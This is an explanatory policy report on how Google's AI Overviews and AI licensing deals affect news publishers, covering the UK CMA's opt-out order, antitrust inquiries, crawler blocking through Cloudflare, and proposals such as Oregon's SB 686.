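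### Judge Mehta's refusal

In 2024 a US judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in general search. When he decided on remedies in September 2025, before most of this evidence existed, he declined to give publishers a way to keep their work out of Google's AI products. He wrote that he had heard "no testimony from a single publisher" and that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it."

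Radsch replies that the evidence now exists, though it came too late for that case. It would have answered only part of Mehta's objection, because the experiment shows that overviews reduce visits to websites but not that letting publishers opt out would restore them. Agarwal and Sen doubt that an opt-out would do so.

Mehta also banned exclusive contracts for default placement but let Google keep paying phone makers and browser companies to make it their default search engine. Open Markets has asked the appeals court to ban the payments. If a ban helped rival search engines grow, a publisher would lose less traffic by leaving Google, unless the rivals also kept readers on their own pages.

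### The British order

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could act without first proving that Google had broken competition law. Under a 2024 statute, it can set rules for a company it has designated as having "strategic market status." It designated Google in October 2025. On June 3, 2026, the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* set out the first such rules for Google.

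Google must let publishers keep pages it crawls for search out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and products outside search, such as the Gemini assistant. The rule covers training as well as grounding, although Google need not remove what its models have already learned. For grounding in search, publishers must be able to exclude a whole section of a site or a single page. Google may not get around a refusal by acquiring the same articles elsewhere, though it may still use open-source datasets. It also may not penalize publishers that refuse, for example by lowering their ordinary search ranking. It must credit its sources clearly and give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their work in AI features.

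Most of these duties took effect on December 3, 2026. Control over single pages is due in March 2027, and the order runs until October 2030. It applies only to answers shown to people in the UK.

Google had objected that page-level control would require constant recrawling and give users an inconsistent service. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the decision, found no evidence that it would need more crawling, and Google eventually agreed it could build the control within nine months. Several publishers also asked for separate choices about AI Overviews and AI Mode, partly because they felt they had to appear in the more prominent overviews. The CMA refused because it feared that too many controls would make it harder for publishers to choose.

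The Center says it was "at the forefront" of urging the CMA to protect publishers early. Radsch also says it campaigned for the rule against retaliation. Its influence is hard to separate from that of the BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*'s owner and several trade groups, which also pressed the CMA for stronger controls. In the Open Markets Institute's *UK Publisher Protections a First in Holding Google Accountable*, Montoya welcomed the order but said regulators must secure "real-world outcomes, not merely procedural compliance."

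Google began testing its own opt-out in the UK on the day of the order and made it available to websites worldwide on August 31. The first version applied only to a whole website or to a part that the owner had registered with Google as a separate property. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026), Google also began to report how often a site's pages appeared in its AI features, but not how many clicks they received. Publishers need the click counts more when deciding whether to opt out.

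### Why one publisher's refusal achieves little

If twenty newspapers cover the same storm and one opts out, Google can write its overview from the other nineteen. The overview still sits above that paper's link, and many readers still stop reading there, but the paper has given up its chance of a link inside the overview. If all twenty refused, Google would have much less to summarize, but each paper has little reason to go first.

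This is why Radsch thinks that letting publishers opt out one at a time will do little to reverse the damage. Agarwal and Sen agree that the overview itself is the problem, no matter who supplied its text. But they overstate the loss when they write that a publisher, whether it opts in or out, is unlikely to receive "any traffic" from a search with an overview. In their own results, each such search still sent websites an average of 0.37 clicks.

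The same results suggest that publishers may lose little traffic by opting out of AI Overviews. If 1,000 searches still produce about 520 clicks, and links inside overviews supply a dozen of them, an average site that opted out would lose about 2 percent of its clicks from Google. That supports the advice of speakers at a Press Gazette conference, who urged publishers to experiment with the new controls (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google*).

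Opting out may also have drawbacks that an average doesn't show. Google has reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its trial program of paid AI deals if they opt out. The British order forbids penalties for opting out, but its examples concern treatment in search, so it isn't clear whether Google may withhold a deal. John Shehata of the analytics firm NewzDash expects that opting out will also remove publishers from the Top Stories boxes that sometimes appear inside overviews, though Google had not confirmed this when Search Engine Journal reported it.

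Publishers also have some reason to fear losses they can't easily trace. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that news sites that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7 percent of their traffic within six weeks. Traffic also fell in a panel of human readers, so fewer bot visits don't fully explain the decline. The cause remains uncertain, and those publishers blocked crawlers instead of using Google's new opt-out, but an editor could reasonably hesitate to use the opt-out.

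Refusing to appear in AI Overviews should work better when a publisher has the only account of an event. A town's only newspaper could keep its school board report out of an overview, at least until another site repeated the facts. Page-level control will make this easier to try, because the paper could withhold only its exclusive stories.

Radsch would prefer an opt-in rule. Many website owners will never look at Google's settings, so such a rule would remove their pages from overviews, and Google would have fewer substitutes for a newspaper that refused. Agarwal and Sen suggest changing the results page by making links to sources more prominent and paying more attention to where the overview sits. This would address the loss of visits more directly than requiring consent would, but a regulator would have to supervise the design of Google's results.

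Respondents had warned the CMA that publishers might feel unable to opt out because users increasingly relied on overviews. The CMA maintains that the order will improve publishers' bargaining position. It has said it will, if necessary, bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value," which could include payment terms.

### The European and Brazilian inquiries

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into AI Overviews and AI Mode in 2025. The Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS reported in *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) that officials were concerned that Google gave publishers no way to keep their content out of the two features. The Commission is also examining Google's use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI. Google's new opt-out may address the complaint about consent, but it does not address the complaint about lost traffic.

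Brazil's competition authority, CADE, had been considering whether to close a case about Google's use of news in Search and Google News. In November 2025, the Center and other members of the CTRL+J alliance urged CADE to reopen the inquiry. CADE voted unanimously in April 2026 to continue with a broader investigation. According to Radsch, CADE's members recognized that AI Overviews had made a dispute about short extracts more serious.

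Both inquiries were still open on November 20, 2026, when Radsch urged the authorities to use the new experiment. The experiment is good evidence that overviews divert visits. But Agarwal and Sen caution that they did not define a market or study whether Google had shut out competitors, so an authority would have to establish those points separately to prove an antitrust violation.

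## The market for licensing news to AI companies

The British order lets publishers keep their work out of Google's AI answers, but it doesn't make Google pay for what it uses. A few publishers have negotiated their own deals. News Corp's five-year agreement with OpenAI is worth a reported $250 million, and Amazon reportedly agreed to pay *The New York Times* about $20 million a year (Price, *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace*, 2026). Most publishers have no such deal. In April 2026 Radsch and Montoya published *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, a report for the Center on who buys and sells news for AI and on what terms. They concluded that the market will not correct itself without new laws.

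### Which publishers have deals

Radsch and Montoya drew on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing startups. They found that the market has three tiers. The top tier consists of direct contracts between large AI companies and well-known publishers. OpenAI has about 35 of these, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has about 20 outlets in its program. The terms are mostly secret, so a publisher has little to compare an offer with.

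More than a dozen intermediaries connect publishers with AI developers. TollBit charges AI companies for access to a site and takes nothing from the publisher, while ProRata keeps 50 percent, as Radsch explained in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026). Microsoft has opened its own marketplace, starting with eight invited publishers.

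The bottom tier, which earns nothing from licensing, contains most local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and indigenous media, and publishers in languages other than English. Being small need not keep a publisher in this tier. In Denmark, a collective representing 99 percent of the country's publishers signed with ProRata.

The Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* blames the market's troubles on "three major structural flaws" but does not list them. Radsch's own summary, *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026), emphasizes the exclusion of small publishers, the secrecy that leaves other publishers "negotiating blind," and a "double bind" in which the companies whose AI products take readers away from publishers also control the marketplaces where publishers go to replace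 the lost income.

The market has become harder for sellers since the report came out. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes Rob Kelly's finding that training is becoming less common in the 99 licensing deals he has logged. Pachal (2026) writes in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that the largest agreements also appear to be slowing. Some publishers have sued instead. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, reported new suits by American newspapers against Brave Software and by Canadian publishers against Anthropic.

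Radsch thinks the deals will help publishers in court, because judges deciding fair use consider harm to a work's market, and signed licenses show that a market exists. The argument is partly circular, because a lost license fee counts as harm only if the law entitled the publisher to charge for that use.

### Pages copied and readers returned

Licensing has not protected publishers from the loss of traffic. Early in 2025, AI users clicked through to publishers with direct deals 8.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for publishers without them. By the end of the year the rates had fallen to 1.3 and 0.27 percent, and even the higher rate brings too little traffic to support a newsroom. Radsch writes that the advantage had "essentially evaporated," which is too strong, since the rate for publishers with deals was still almost five times as high. Most of those publishers are also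 famous brands, which readers might click more often anyway.

The report also compares the number of pages AI companies copy with the number of visitors they send back:

| Company | Pages crawled for each visitor sent |
|---|---|
| Google, in its early years | 2 |
| Google, now | about 13 to 16 |
| Perplexity | 369 |
| OpenAI | about 1,700 |
| Anthropic | about 73,000 |

At OpenAI's rate, a local paper could have 17,000 articles copied and get ten readers in return. AI services supply 0.04 percent of publishers' visits from other sites.

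These ratios are a poor measure of what the articles are worth. Crawlers that gather text for training do not send readers back, so a company that trains heavily will have a high ratio however many links its chatbot provides. The number of pages copied also does not show how often a model uses them. The ratios do show that the old exchange, in which publishers gave free access in return for visitors, cannot pay for news on AI services.

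### Content cannibalization

Radsch and Montoya use "content cannibalization" for a process in which AI systems damage their own sources. When an AI company uses a newspaper's reporting to answer questions, fewer people visit the newspaper's website. The newspaper earns less and lays off reporters. The AI company then has less new reporting to draw on, and its answers get worse.

The first steps are well supported, but the last depends on the subject. AI models have continued to improve while machine-written text has spread across the web, so a general decline looks unlikely. But no model can supply local facts, such as how a school board voted, if nobody attended the meeting. An AI company might still lose few customers over such gaps, and so have little reason to pay for a reporter.

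Radsch thinks AI companies' dependence on journalism gives publishers bargaining power. But each AI company would prefer that a rival pay to keep newspapers alive, since anyone can repeat the facts once a newspaper publishes them. This free-rider problem is a stronger reason than the prospect of AI collapse to accept her conclusion that the market will not fix itself. She cites a European Parliament study that recommends compulsory licensing with royalties set by a regulator.

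### Blocking crawlers or charging them

For three decades, publishers have relied on robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site that crawlers should not visit, but crawlers can ignore it. According to the April report, the rate at which AI bots bypassed these restrictions rose from 3.3 to 12.9 percent in six months. Some technology companies also say that robots.txt doesn't apply to an AI agent browsing on a user's behalf.

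Cloudflare can enforce a publisher's refusal to admit AI crawlers because it stands between websites and their visitors and handles about 20 percent of web traffic. *AI and the Future of Independent Journalism* (Radsch, 2026) describes how it does this. Since the summer of 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers from the sites it manages unless the owner gives permission. It uses cryptography to verify which company a crawler belongs to. A publisher can admit crawlers that index pages for search and refuse those that collect text for training. Selected publishers in a trial can also set a price per page, which Cloudflare collects from the AI company and passes on to them.

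Longman edited this white paper, which the *Washington Monthly* released in May 2026 to launch its in-house think tank. Radsch welcomes the technology because it gives small publishers protection they could not win through lawsuits. It also creates the scarcity a market needs, since few companies will pay for articles they can take for free. She notes that bots also impose costs, which the white paper puts at up to 20 percent of a publisher's web revenue. However, the study described in its footnote found a 20 percent increase in operating costs, a different and possibly much smaller amount.

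A crawler's operator can still lie about its purpose, and an AI agent can imitate a human reader. Few publishers will block Google's search crawler. An AI company may also be able to buy the text from someone else. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) reports that data brokers have built an estimated $1 billion business reselling scraped content. Radsch wants legislation against resellers who evade a publisher's terms.

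Radsch's larger worry is that Cloudflare could become to AI licensing what Google became to advertising. It could set technical standards that small publishers can't meet, or charge too much for its services. Cloudflare would not disclose its commission, but Radsch reports that it appears set to take 30 percent, citing two people with direct knowledge and remarks by its chief executive. Publishers would keep 70 percent, almost exactly the share Google says it leaves them in ad tech.

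Cloudflare's incentives are better than Google's, though. It has no leading chatbot to supply with news, so it earns more when AI companies pay publishers more. Microsoft has the opposite incentive in its marketplace because it also buys news there for its Copilot assistant, so the double bind describes Microsoft better than Cloudflare. That could change, as it did in advertising when Google bought DoubleClick, and Radsch expects the big technology companies to try to buy the licensing startups.

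The white paper proposes that intermediaries publish their rules and commissions, treat publishers equally, and use open standards so that customers can switch. Radsch also recommends that AI companies keep crawling records that outsiders can audit. Her first recommendation, antitrust action against concentrated buyers, may matter most, because even an honest intermediary will get publishers a low price if only a few AI companies buy news.

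### What is news worth to an AI company?

In a 2024 brief, *What is the Value of Journalism to AI?*, Radsch proposed that publishers charge separately for three uses of their work: building a model, improving it through further training, and supplying it with articles when it answers a question. Prices would also depend on the type of journalism. For example, an AI search company might bid for local or breaking news, while a developer might buy an archive for training. In the Open Markets Institute's announcement of the brief, Lynn called the valuation of news in AI systems a "critical issue."

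The brief makes a good case that old articles have continuing value. At Miso.ai, a startup that builds answer engines, 80 percent of answers relied on material more than 30 days old. Radsch is less successful in deriving a benchmark from Google's $60 million deal with Reddit. She divides the price among Reddit's 50 million daily users and gets 83 cents each, but the correct figure is $1.20. Either way, a price per forum user is little help in valuing a newspaper investigation that took six months.

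Sag thinks licensing can't work for training at internet scale. He calculates that *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, used to train Meta's Llama 3. One article adds almost nothing to such a model, so he sees little reason to negotiate over it. He finds licensing more plausible when an AI system quotes or closely paraphrases an article it has just looked up.

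Radsch says charging only for lookup is a "category error", because lookup is useless without a model that publishers' work helped to train. She has a point about how the system works, but a seller's price also depends on what the seller can withhold. Publishers can refuse access to future articles, but they need help from a court or legislature to be paid for past training.

Sag's calculation also helps explain why the Center wants publishers to bargain together. A developer can easily do without any one archive, so publishers who negotiate separately are likely to receive much less than their combined work is worth.

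Estimates of that combined value vary with the method. In *Paying for News* (2023), Patrick Holder, Haaris Mateen and colleagues calculated that Google owed American publishers more than $10 billion a year for using news in search, and that Meta owed just under $2 billion. They estimated how much extra revenue news and the platforms create together, then assigned half to each side. An even split is a reasonable starting assumption, but publishers might not get one in practice. If their weaker position earned them only a quarter of the extra revenue, both amounts would fall by half.

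### The Center's remedies and Oregon's SB 686

The Center wants Congress to create a statutory license, under which AI companies could use news but would have to pay set rates, much as radio stations pay for music. Publishers could opt out and negotiate their own deals. This is hard to reconcile with the Center's call for opt-in consent, because an AI company could use an article before its publisher had agreed. Radsch answers that explicit consent should be the rule until a statutory license exists.

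Other proposals would let publishers bargain as a group, force AI companies to disclose their deals and data sources, and trace which articles contributed to an answer. Radsch would impose heavier duties on the largest AI companies than on small ones, partly to meet the objection that licensing favors the richest developers. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) also raises this objection.

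States can't rewrite copyright law, but Radsch thinks they can help publishers bargain. Her main example in 2025 was Oregon's SB 686. *SB 686 B Staff Measure Summary* (Porter, 2025) explains that the bill barred certain platforms from accessing a news provider's content for an Oregon audience without an agreement. Platforms could negotiate, go to arbitration or pay a lump sum. According to Missoula Current, the lump sums were $104 million and $18 million, for a total of $122 million a year.

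Radsch supported the bill in written testimony in April 2025. She noted that it covered crawling and scraping and could therefore apply to AI. She predicted that Google and Meta would threaten to remove news from their services, as they had elsewhere. Legislators had already expressed constitutional concerns about a "must-carry" rule that would forbid such removal, and she urged them to reconsider it.

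The Senate rejected SB 686 by 15 to 14 on June 24, 2025, and sent it back to committee with less than a week left in the session (Dole, 2025). The Republican leader, Dan Bonham, had cited the platforms' threats and legal concerns, according to the Local News Initiative's *Tech Giants Win Again* (2025). The bill's sponsor, Khanh Pham, introduced a successor, SB 1580, in February 2026.

Meta carried out such a threat in Canada, where it removed news after a similar law passed in 2023. Google agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year, and Radsch thinks this was probably because search is less useful without news. AI services that answer questions are more like search than a social network, so Google's response may be the better guide to what AI companies would do.

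### Objections to paying for news

Large publishers may collect most of the money. Radsch acknowledges that this happened in Australia, where a 2021 law led Google and Meta to make deals worth an estimated A$220 million a year. She replies that large newsrooms employ thousands of people and conduct expensive investigations, and that payments based on traffic naturally favor them. SB 686 would have divided 90 percent of its central fund largely by headcount, according to *Problem-Plagued Oregon Journalism Bill Fails to Pass the State Senate* (2025) by Free Press, a group that campaigns for media reform. This would have given a small newsroom with few readers a larger share than a traffic formula would. Free Press still thought the bill fell well short of supporting local news. Senator Janeen Sollman voted no partly because she feared it would harm independent outlets, as she wrote in *Vote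 Explanation for Senate Bill 686 B* (2025).

Payments could also make newsrooms dependent on companies they cover. Many AI deals include access to AI tools as well as money, and van Drunen (2025) warns that relying on outside companies for such tools and the infrastructure behind them can threaten media freedom. Radsch has argued that voluntary grants from Google and Meta left news outlets "beholden" to them, and she prefers payments required by law because a company can't withdraw them to punish a critical story.

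A legal duty removes only some of that pressure. Under SB 1580, arbitrators could award publishers a percentage of a platform's ad revenue, so newspapers would earn more whenever Google did and might hesitate to campaign for its breakup. Longman saw hundreds of small advertisers as a source of independence, which a handful of AI companies can't offer.

Google is testing paid AI deals with publishers and has reportedly threatened to exclude those that opt out of AI Overviews. A publisher that voluntarily accepts such terms licenses its articles and also gives up its right to refuse. Google can then rely on those articles as a substitute for the work of publishers that do refuse, which weakens the whole industry's bargaining position. A statutory license would avoid this problem if it paid publishers the same rate whether or not they had used Google's opt-out for other products.

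The hardest objection for the Center is that the state would have to decide who counts as a journalist. SB 686 paid "digital journalism providers," which had to be defined, and a headcount formula requires someone to decide which employees qualify. Under SB 1580, a board appointed by the governor would also award grants from part of the money, according to BillTrack50. Radsch's testimony does not answer this objection. A license based on copyright could avoid much of the difficulty by paying whoever owns an article, but the Center also wants guaranteed places for local and independent media, which would have to be defined too.

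*Failing to Save the Press*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, rejects the approach altogether. It argues that bargaining laws in Australia and Canada and the European Union's special copyright for press publishers have failed to support public service journalism, and that governments should subsidize it directly. This funding would not depend on platforms' willingness to carry news. But the state would have to choose which newsrooms to support, and those newsrooms would depend on a government they also cover.
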